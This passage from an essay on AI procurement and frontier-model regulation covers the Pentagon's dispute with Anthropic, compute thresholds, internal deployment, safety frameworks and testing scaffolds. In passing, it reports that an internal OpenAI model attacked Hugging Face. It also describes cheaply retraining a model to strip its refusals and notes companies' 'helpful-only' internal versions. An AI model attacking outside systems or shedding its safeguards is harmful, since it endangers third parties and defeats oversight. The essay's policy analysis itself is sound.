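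Counting bids can reveal some of those cases. In *Uncovering High-Level Corruption* (2020), the political scientists Mihály Fazekas and Gábor Kocsis used official records of 2.8 million contracts in 28 European countries from 2009 to 2014. They looked for contracts that attracted only one bid in markets where several companies could have competed, and combined this with other warning signs in the tendering process. The resulting country ranking broadly agreed with established measures of corruption.

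This supports using single bids as a warning sign across many contracts, but one bid proves little about a particular purchase. A new technology may have only one maker, or rivals may not bid because they have made the same calculation as B's maker in the invented tender. An honest agency locked into one vendor would look much the same in these records as a corrupt one.

### What M-25-22 requires for AI

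The 2025 memorandum on buying AI addresses vendor lock-in at most stages of a purchase. Agencies should research the market broadly and look for new companies that have not considered working with the government. The memorandum strongly encourages agencies to describe the outcome they want instead of listing detailed tasks, which may include unnecessary requirements. Agencies should also use product demonstrations to look for obstacles to changing suppliers later.

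Contracts must then include terms that reduce the risk that switching suppliers becomes too expensive. These can require the supplier to pass on its knowledge, make data and models portable, give the agency rights to code written under the contract, and be open about prices. Agencies must test products with their own data, which the supplier should not be able to see. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should plan the data transfer with the supplier.

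These terms would have helped B's maker in the invented tender. They apply to contracts tendered from about the end of September 2025 and to older contracts renewed after that date. An agency that renews an old contract must therefore deal with lock-in even if the first buyer ignored it, although the supplier will be better able to refuse or charge for better terms.

The memorandum has large exceptions for the intelligence agencies, AI that forms part of a national security system, and ordinary commercial software in which AI is a minor feature. The most prominent American dispute over dependence on an AI supplier arose on military networks, an area covered by the first two exceptions.

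### Claude at the Pentagon

Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. It announced a partnership with the data company Palantir in November 2024 to provide Claude to defence and intelligence agencies, and signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar contracts that summer, so the Pentagon had alternative suppliers.

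Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a later court opinion:

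- **24 February:** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the wording.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk".
- **6 March:** The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

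Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the supply-chain risk label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government first acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. The two companies' stated aims were therefore closer than the outcome suggests, though the companies may have differed over who would interpret the limits.

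### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that the judge found the designation was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. According to Gellis and Masnick, in *supply chain risk*, she also found that the government had denied the company due process, and she permanently blocked the measures. These included an order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

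On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent it from performing tasks the department considered necessary and authorised.

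On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

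### How dependent was the Pentagon?

Being first did not protect Anthropic. The Pentagon found another supplier for classified work almost at once and was willing to disrupt its work to remove Claude, so in that sense it was not locked in. But replacing a product takes much longer than signing a contract, and the department allowed up to 180 days for removal. It has published no figures for what the change cost or how well the replacements worked, so outsiders can't tell how expensive the dependence was.

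The government also still wanted Anthropic's products. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the designation might have cut the government off from Claude Mythos, the best product for some security work. Some agencies decided to use Mythos anyway, and the White House reopened talks with Amodei. Cato argued that the Pentagon could instead have cancelled the contract, hired another company and kept the option of returning to Anthropic. That would have been less disruptive if the only problem was a disagreement over terms. But it would not have addressed the fear Katsas described, because a contractor could still have built Claude into a system the military used.

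This fear reflects a kind of dependence that data formats and staff training don't explain. An AI developer may update a model throughout the contract, whereas a truck maker can't easily change how a truck drives after delivery. M-25-22 encourages agencies to set performance standards for new versions and to require a return to the old version if a new one fails. Such terms might have reduced the Pentagon's worry, but the memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems. The terms also wouldn't have settled whether the military could use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

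Claude's early position doesn't seem to have made its design the standard for later military models, at least in public documents. The lasting requirement may be the "any lawful use" wording, which is the opposite of what Anthropic wanted. If Hegseth ordered that wording with Anthropic's restrictions in mind, the first supplier influenced the terms for later ones by leading the buyer to reject such restrictions. The order came a month before the confrontation, but the timing alone doesn't establish his motive.

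### When purchasing terms reach other companies

A purchasing condition legally binds only the companies that accept it, but it can affect others, most directly through subcontracts. A main contractor has to pass some government terms on to its suppliers, who may pass them on to their own suppliers. The June 2026 proposals to rewrite the federal rulebook list the clauses that contractors must pass down to suppliers of commercial products.

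This has already happened with AI in the Anthropic dispute. Defence contractors are barred from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so a software company that has never sold to the government might have to remove Claude from a product to keep a contractor as a customer. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty. The California judgment stopped the ban from extending to business unrelated to defence.

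Companies can also spread a government's terms by selling the same product to everyone. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A developer could make a special version for federal customers, but if that is too expensive or awkward, it may change its general model instead. The purchasing condition will then affect people who have no dealings with the government. It is hard to measure how often this has happened, since developers change their models for many reasons and rarely explain each change.

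Some purchasing terms are hard to confine to government sales. M-25-22 suggests that agencies favour suppliers who offer uniform, publicly available prices and treat other businesses on comparable terms. A company that adopts these practices has to change how it deals with its private customers as well.

The government has limited influence over an industry if it buys only a small part of what the industry sells, as it did with computers under the Orange Book. A frontier developer with many private customers can give up a military contract, as Anthropic did, but a small company that sells mainly to defence contractors has much less choice, even if it has never signed a government contract.

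## What frontier AI rules assume about the model

A purchasing condition applies only to companies that sell to the government or to its contractors. The European Union, California and New York have written broader laws that cover frontier models in general. Lawmakers had to describe a product that was still changing, so their laws contain assumptions about what makes a model capable, when it becomes dangerous, who builds it and how to test it. Some of these assumptions came from one company's product, while others were shared across the industry.

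### Capability and training compute

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, in the text published by ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

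According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Act initially set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing. Training one cost tens of millions of euros. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 and the best-known product of its time, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. Other companies soon crossed it too. LexisNexis lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's Large 2 among the models that had done so before the EU finished its code of practice.

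Lawmakers had good reasons to count the operations used in training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and that outsiders can check it without seeing the company's secrets. The figure also rises with cost, so the duties fall on the companies with the most money. In the years before the Act, more training had fairly reliably produced more capable models.

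A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's compute threshold. V3 nevertheless performed very well for its cost.

The link between training and capability has also weakened. In September 2024, two months after the EU published the Act, OpenAI released o1, a model that uses much more computation for each answer. Erben and colleagues add that developers now use models to write training data for other models, which makes it harder to say what counts as training.

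### A weaker model above the line and a stronger one below it

P and Q are hypothetical models. P is large and answers quickly. Q has a quarter as many parameters, but its maker trained it to reason at length before answering.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 50 billion |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
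| Above the EU's line? | Yes | No |
| Above the American states' line? | No | No |
| Hacking tasks solved with 1,000 tokens each | 30% | 15% |
| Hacking tasks solved with 100,000 tokens each | 32% | 65% |

Extra time barely improves P's results because its maker never trained it to use that time. With 100,000 tokens per task, Q solves twice as many tasks as P, but the Act presumes systemic risk only for P.

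Adding the computation used to run the model to the total would not fix this. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so one of Q's long answers takes 10¹⁶ operations. An attacker would benefit from the first such answer, but Q is 4 × 10²⁴ operations below the threshold and would reach it only after 400 million of them.

The Act provides ways to correct both mistakes. P's maker can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, though under Article 52 such arguments are expected to succeed only "exceptionally". The European Commission can designate Q on other grounds, such as its test results, its number of users or the tools it can access.

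### Which way should the line move?

Erben and colleagues treat the threshold as a first filter that can make some errors, because the Commission can still designate models it misses. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche are more critical in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), but they accept that a simple number got the law working while officials had little experience. They expect the threshold to matter less as the AI Office learns to judge models individually. Wang and colleagues doubt that it measures the right thing. They argue that regulators choose compute and model size because these are easy to measure, although both are poor proxies for many of the harms that depend on how people use a model.

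Officials still have to update a compute threshold used as a filter, and whether they raise or lower it depends on which models they want to catch. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the compute of the leading models had kept growing 4.5-fold a year for three more years, officials would have had to raise the threshold about ninetyfold to keep catching only the leaders. But training methods also improve. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, officials would have to lower the threshold to an eighth of its level to catch every model as capable as those of three years earlier.

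Erben and colleagues recommended raising the compute threshold to 10²⁶, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, mainly because of the regulator's limited capacity. The unit that evaluates models for the EU had 36 staff in July 2026, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If 30 models were above the threshold, the unit would have about one person per model.

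Regulators could also count users. Meyers and colleagues consider this simpler to measure and harder to game. The CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a Commission study that develops the idea. Counting users suits risks that grow as more people use a model, such as manipulation. A user count would have missed Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed officials when only a few dozen organisations had access.

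### Has anyone changed the number?

The European Commission's guidelines also use training compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, and the Commission has already raised that threshold once, before the guidelines were final. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the consultation draft suggested 10²² operations and the final version of July 2025 uses 10²³.

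The 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk has proved harder to change. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, without passing a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from an internal note that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

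The EU amended the AI Act on 29 May. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes changes that dealt with missing standards and national enforcement, and there is no public sign that they changed the compute threshold. In California, a state department must recommend any updates to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them.

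This looks more like delay than lock-in, since the Commission can easily change the number and several governments want it to. A bigger weakness in the first-filter defence is that the same internal note postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, which officials would need to designate a model like Q consistently.

### Risk before release

Product-safety law usually applies when a company puts a product on the market. A faulty toaster endangers few people while it is still in the factory. A frontier model can do a great deal of work and cause some damage even if the company that built it never releases it. An internal OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, days before the EU's new powers over such models took effect.

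*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, deal with models that developers use only in-house. Such models often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Companies run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let a model change code or start training runs.

| Rules | What they require for internal use | What they leave out |
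|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably cover models a company puts into service "for own use"; incident reports throughout a model's life | Detailed model reports begin only when the model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | A risk review before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house; confidential summaries every quarter | No definition of "extensively" and no register of developers |
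| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same, plus a register of large developers | No definition of "extensively" and no list of internal models |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Developers hand over code, data and weights on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once outsiders have access |

One of the three gaps Kwon and Casper found is that the scope of the rules is often unclear, because a model that helps to build its successor is both a research project and a working tool. Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems built only for scientific research. They think this exemption should not cover commercial development, but no court has tested the point.

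Compliance checks also assume that a product stays the same between versions. A developer might assess an internal model in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March it could be much more capable, even if no single change counted as "material" under the company's own criteria. Public products change too, but developers have a reason to release them in distinct versions because customers depend on them.

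Regulators can't easily ask about a model they don't know exists. Users, researchers and journalists may report problems with a public model, but for an internal one, officials depend on the company, a whistleblower or an accident. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives it 72 hours, but neither deadline gives officials any information about the months before the incident. The quarterly summaries might, but neither state has a way to check them against the underlying tests.

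Kwon and Casper's reading supports a claim about what the law covers, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous models escape oversight. A rule broad enough to count every experiment as deployment would require researchers to file paperwork before they knew whether an idea worked. Regulators could instead base rules on what a model does, such as work the company relies on or tasks that involve sensitive infrastructure. They would still depend on the company to describe that work honestly. A limit on the total computation an internal model may use would be easier to check, but computation might not reflect the risk.

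European officials have begun to seek information from inside AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 27 November it invited experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks whether these evaluators should see internal-only models and logs of internal use. Such access could close much of the information gap, but the workshop is not until January 2027 and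 the Commission is so far only collecting proposals.

The American testing framework keeps the older assumption. It ties early access to a model's release, so officials may first see a model after the company has used it for months.

### ChatGPT and the three-layer chain

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when it could assume that most AI products had one purpose, such as running a machine or assisting a judge. Its rules applied to each "AI system", and the company that put the system on the market carried most of the duties. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act.

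Meyers and colleagues explain that ChatGPT undermined the proposal because it had no single purpose and the model behind it could also run inside other companies' products, such as Microsoft's Copilot. Companies that built systems argued that they couldn't answer for a model they hadn't made, and model developers said the same about uses they hadn't chosen. Lawmakers settled the argument by adding a separate set of duties for general-purpose models. The Act now has three layers, in which one company develops a model, another builds a system on it and a third puts the system to use. The model's developer has to give the next company the documents it needs.

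Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to other developers' models, supported the research but are not responsible for its conclusions. The research identifies several kinds of product that fit the three layers badly.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes over the original developer's duties for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For model P, that is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a company retrains P with 10²¹ operations so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The retraining removes one of P's main protections but uses less than 0.01% of the original compute, far below the indicative threshold.

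In distillation, a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which can keep much of the large model's ability. When the original developer does this, the guidelines treat the copy as part of the original model. They don't extend this to copies that other companies make, so a rival's copy could fall below the threshold and still have some of the same dangerous abilities.

The Act also contains little about the platforms through which many customers get their models. Google's platform hosts more than 130 models and Microsoft's more than 1,700. A platform could warn all its customers about a dangerous flaw, but the Act's "distributor" category mostly covers finished systems. A platform that only hosts a model also can't do everything the law requires of the model's developer.

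AI agents are even harder to classify. The same agent might negotiate a contract and then sort job applications, and the second task could bring it under the rules for high-risk systems. The Act puts most of the burden on the provider, but the company that uses the agent sets its goals and permissions and so may create much of the risk.

The EU has had this problem before with its telecommunications rules, which were written around traditional phone companies. Many internet calling services fell outside the definition, even when customers used them for the same purpose. Phone companies complained for years that this was unfair, and traditional calls were already in decline by the time lawmakers removed the distinction.

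Meyers and colleagues recommend general principles for sharing information after release, so that every company in the chain has to pass on what the others need. They argue from how the market is organised and give no figures for what the present structure costs. The three layers also spare many small firms. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its approach lets "the vast majority of developers" build on existing models without excessive burdens. A duty on every company in the chain to share information could reduce that relief.

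### How a company policy became a legal duty

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined levels of dangerous capability, set stricter safeguards for each higher level and committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised governments they would publish policies of this kind.

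Lawmakers then made the practice compulsory or close to it. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign its safety chapter to write a Safety and Security Framework. SB 53, which California's governor signed that September, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Kwon and Casper describe several things the framework must contain, and New York largely copied these requirements. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and when a change to a model is large enough to require new disclosures. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

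The laws adopted the form of the company policies but very little of their content. Neither state adopted Anthropic's capability levels or its promise to pause, and the European code leaves such choices to each signatory. Some requirements came from elsewhere. The code also requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates these roles to good practice in other safety-critical industries.

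This distinction mattered when the companies changed their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked and added the clause that let it weaken safeguards in response to a careless rival. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer bound it to pause regardless of what competitors did. The law still required Anthropic to have a policy, but the policy no longer contained its central promise.

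Under the law, a developer can weaken its framework and still comply, as long as it publishes the new version and follows it. The law does stop companies from quietly dropping their frameworks, and it lets outsiders compare versions. But holding companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Nobody has shown that this is why Anthropic or OpenAI revised their frameworks, and competition is at least as likely an explanation.

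By the tests of lock-in, the duty to write a framework is present but places little burden on unusual designs. An open-weight developer can write a framework as easily as a closed one, even if it has fewer safeguards to put in it. In Europe, the code has also become more important because the EU has not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models. European Parliament Research explains that the Commission presents the code as comparable to such standards, though only a formal standard would give a company a legal presumption of compliance.

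### One test set-up for every model

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools". Standardising a test is difficult when the product has no fixed purpose. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators of a hiring tool know what it should do and which inputs it will receive, and can repeat each other's tests. Evaluators of a general-purpose model have to choose the tasks themselves, and those tasks often don't resemble what people do with the model.

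They also need software around the model, often called a scaffold, which gives it instructions, lets it run commands and controls when it stops. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in late 2025 that changing only the scaffold altered scores on a test of fixing software bugs by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. In early 2026 METR tested whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did better in the companies' own coding tools, and found no clear improvement over its general-purpose scaffolds.

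These results are compatible because a poor scaffold can limit a model's performance, while a good general one may do about as well as the developer's own. METR's comparison covered models from two large closed developers, and evaluators have had plenty of practice with those models. It doesn't show that the same scaffold would suit a model that calls tools or manages its memory in an unfamiliar way.

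Suppose officials review any model that scores 60 or more on a hacking test, and they built the scaffold while working with model A.

| | Score in A's scaffold | Score in B's own scaffold | Reviewed under the official test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 | 55 | Yes |
| Model B | 52 | 66 | No |

B's maker would complain about a low score on a commercial benchmark, but it has every reason to keep quiet about this one, because the low score exempts B from review. An attacker who uses B's own scaffold will get a more dangerous system than the one tested. A test calibrated on one product can therefore be too lenient on later ones, and no company has an incentive to report the error.

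Officials can reduce the problem by testing each model in several scaffolds and using its best score, though this costs more. The European code partly does this by calling for state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, without prescribing the software. The American government's cyber benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it does the same.

### One company's assumptions and the industry's

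The assumptions have different origins, and those that came from a single company are not always the most restrictive.

| Assumption | Likely origin | Later designs that fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability follows training compute | Several developers' large models | Small models that reason at length |
| Risk begins at release | Product-safety law | Models that stay in-house |
| One company builds the model and others build on it | OpenAI's ChatGPT | Agents, platforms and distilled copies |
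| The developer writes its own safety framework | Anthropic, then its main rivals | Few |
| One test set-up suits every model | Evaluators' need for comparable scores | Models with unfamiliar tools or memory |

The safety framework can be traced most clearly to one company, but it restricts other designs least. ChatGPT prompted the EU to regulate models separately, but by the time the AI Act became law, Anthropic, Google and others were supplying models to other businesses in the same way. The compute threshold and the focus on release exclude more designs, and neither depended on one vendor's design.

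A second or third reference product would therefore not have prevented the largest mistakes. In 2023, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all owed their abilities mainly to large training runs and answered without long reasoning, so a threshold based on all three would not have covered Model Q.

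## Ways to keep a first calibration open to revision

Even a rule calibrated on several products can contain an assumption that later products don't fit, so officials also need ways to correct a rule once it is in force. Suppose a regulator has seen only one AI model, which had a safeguard classifier, and has written this rule: "A developer must run a safeguard classifier on every input and output." Other developers then use different kinds of protection. The regulator could loosen the rule in several ways, each with drawbacks.

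### From a required classifier to a limit on misuse

The most direct remedy is to replace the design standard with a performance standard. The new rule could require that skilled testers with access to the model complete fewer than 5% of a set of dangerous tasks that they couldn't complete without it. A developer could meet this limit with a classifier or anything else that works, so the law would no longer require the first product's safeguard.

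The new rule is much harder to check than the old one. Officials would have to settle five things:

1. Experts write the tasks, such as breaking into an unfamiliar program, and keep them secret so that developers can't train a model to do badly on them.
2. Testers first try the tasks with public tools. Officials replace any task they complete, until 200 remain.
3. Officials set the attackers' budget, for example ten testers with 100 hours each and $50,000 of computing.
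4. Someone checks whether the model's help works. Testers can try a hacking program on a sealed network, but nobody can safely build a biological weapon to see if the instructions were right, so experts would have to judge those from partial steps.
5. Officials allow for chance.

The fifth item is stricter than it sounds. If the true success rate were exactly 5%, testers would complete ten of the 200 tasks on average, but they might complete fewer by luck. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, officials can accept no more than four successes. A model with a true rate of 2% would fail this test about 37% of the time. More tasks would reduce these unfair failures but add work. For a limit of one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 tasks without a single success. These figures assume that successes are independent, which they aren't if one jailbreak works on every task.

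The table gives invented results for five designs.

| Design | Meets the classifier rule? | Tasks completed with the model as supplied | Tasks completed after testers alter it | Meets the misuse limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights, strong classifier | Yes | 3 | – | Yes |
| Closed weights, weak classifier | Yes | 31 | – | No |
| Closed weights, trained to refuse | No | 4 | – | Yes |
| Open weights, trained to refuse | No | 4 | 118 | No |
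| Open weights, dangerous material left out of training | No | 2 | 4 | Yes |

The classifier rule admits one unsafe design and shuts out two safe ones.

### Could an open-weight model pass?

An open-weight model could pass only if it withstood testers who were free to retrain it. Its chances depend on the danger being tested for. A developer might be able to leave out a narrow body of knowledge, such as methods for altering viruses. But hacking is close to ordinary programming, so a model that knew too little to hack might be of little use to programmers. Leicht doubted that such limits would last, because a capable actor could restore the missing abilities with further training.

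Whether a model passes therefore depends on the budget the rule assumes attackers have. If $50,000 of computing can't restore the abilities but $5 million can, the model passes a rule written with criminals in mind and fails one written with a foreign intelligence agency in mind.

Officials could also bring back the first product's assumptions when they set the testing budget. If they had a closed model in mind, they might allow hundreds of hours of prompting but no retraining. The open-weight model trained to refuse would then pass with four successes, even though users could remove its refusals. Officials could also be unfair to open-weight models, by letting testers retrain them while assuming that nobody will ever steal a closed model.

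The baseline is also a problem because a dangerous open-weight model becomes a public tool once someone releases it, and every task it can do then drops out of the test. Later models face an easier test because an earlier developer was careless. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, partly addresses this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form somewhere other than in another general-purpose model. A regulator could similarly let testers use textbooks and search engines for the baseline, but no AI. The drawback is that a developer might then have to prevent misuse that an older model already makes possible.

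### Safety cases

A regulator could instead ask each developer to explain why its own design is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The developer writes the safety case, and someone else reviews it, starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe. A decision-maker, such as a regulator or a company board, then uses it.

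A safety case has four parts. For the open-weight model with filtered training data, they might look like this:

| Part | What the developer would supply |
|---|---|
| Objective | Testers complete fewer than 5% of the dangerous tasks |
| Argument | The model never learned the necessary material, and teaching it costs more than the expected attackers can spend |
| Evidence | An audit of the training data and the results of outsiders' attempts to retrain the model |
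| Scope | Anyone can download and alter the model, but the case holds only while retraining stays that expensive |

Safety cases help when oversight has been calibrated on only one product, because officials don't have to know in advance which features make a model safe. The developer of an unusual design has to justify it, and probably understands it best. A safety case can also specify when it expires. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, as well as some further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

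Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and petrochemicals after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Critics of the older design rules said that companies following them had little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Others say safety cases give false assurance because a good one is hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

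Numbers can also make an AI safety case look more certain than it is. In Buhl and colleagues' example, a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable. A test with 200 tasks provides almost no evidence about a risk that small, so most of the case would rest on judgment. A reviewer who had seen only classifiers might be more convinced by a familiar argument for a classifier than by a better argument for something new.

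### From principles to rules

Officials can also postpone detailed rules until they have seen more products. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules, such as a requirement to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI used that method to train ChatGPT, so such a rule would have made one early product's training method a legal requirement.

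They recommend that policymakers start mostly with principles, have regulators and outsiders closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more detailed over time, at a different pace for each safety practice. In the running example, the regulator might first require developers to "prevent serious misuse", then add the 5% limit once it has a reliable test, and later specify the test procedure.

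Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
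- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Anyone who rejects some of these may prefer more detailed rules from the start. The sixth is the most doubtful in this setting. A regulator with little expertise may write poor rules, but it also needs expertise to judge an unfamiliar design under a vague principle.

Waiting to write detailed rules also postpones calibration without preventing it. If the leading developers all build classifiers while the law contains only principles, officials may later conclude that classifiers are best practice and require them. The delay helps only if developers try different designs in the meantime and officials study them.

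### Rules for large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying rules to large AI developers instead of to particular models. Whether the rules applied would depend on a characteristic of the company, such as its spending on AI research, and not on assumptions about a model's size or training. The company's duties could cover everything it does, including its internal use of models.

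The FRONTIER Act combines this approach with a compute threshold. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties according to the developer's size. The financial thresholds are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
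| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor for continuing checks |

Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

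A company's budget is only a rough guide to how dangerous its models are. A small firm might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training it on a larger model's answers, and be exempt from the duties placed on large developers. Choosing whom to regulate also doesn't settle what the rules require, so a law that covered only large developers could still make all of them use a classifier.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

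A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force if they don't. An expiry clause ends the rule on that date unless they renew it. Expiry is therefore the stronger remedy where politicians would rather leave a bad rule alone, as Pierson expects them to.

The timing of an expiry date matters. In the earlier invented example, replacing an outdated test was worthwhile for the public until the old test was three years old. An expiry date after two years would have forced a decision in time, but one after five years would have been too late.

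Expiry can also remove a rule that people still need. Opponents who lack the votes to repeal it can end it by delaying its renewal. One compromise would let the classifier requirement expire after two years while keeping the duty to prevent serious misuse in force. Officials can also renew a rule out of habit, especially if they see only products designed to meet it.

The FRONTIER Act would have an under secretary of commerce review the requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year and the thresholds for coverage at least every two years. The official could raise the thresholds if they covered too many developers, but could not lower them. As training methods improve, a developer could match one of today's models trained with 10²⁶ operations while using much less compute. If the new model were dangerous but fell below the threshold, Congress would have to change the law to cover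 it.

### Showing that another design is equally safe

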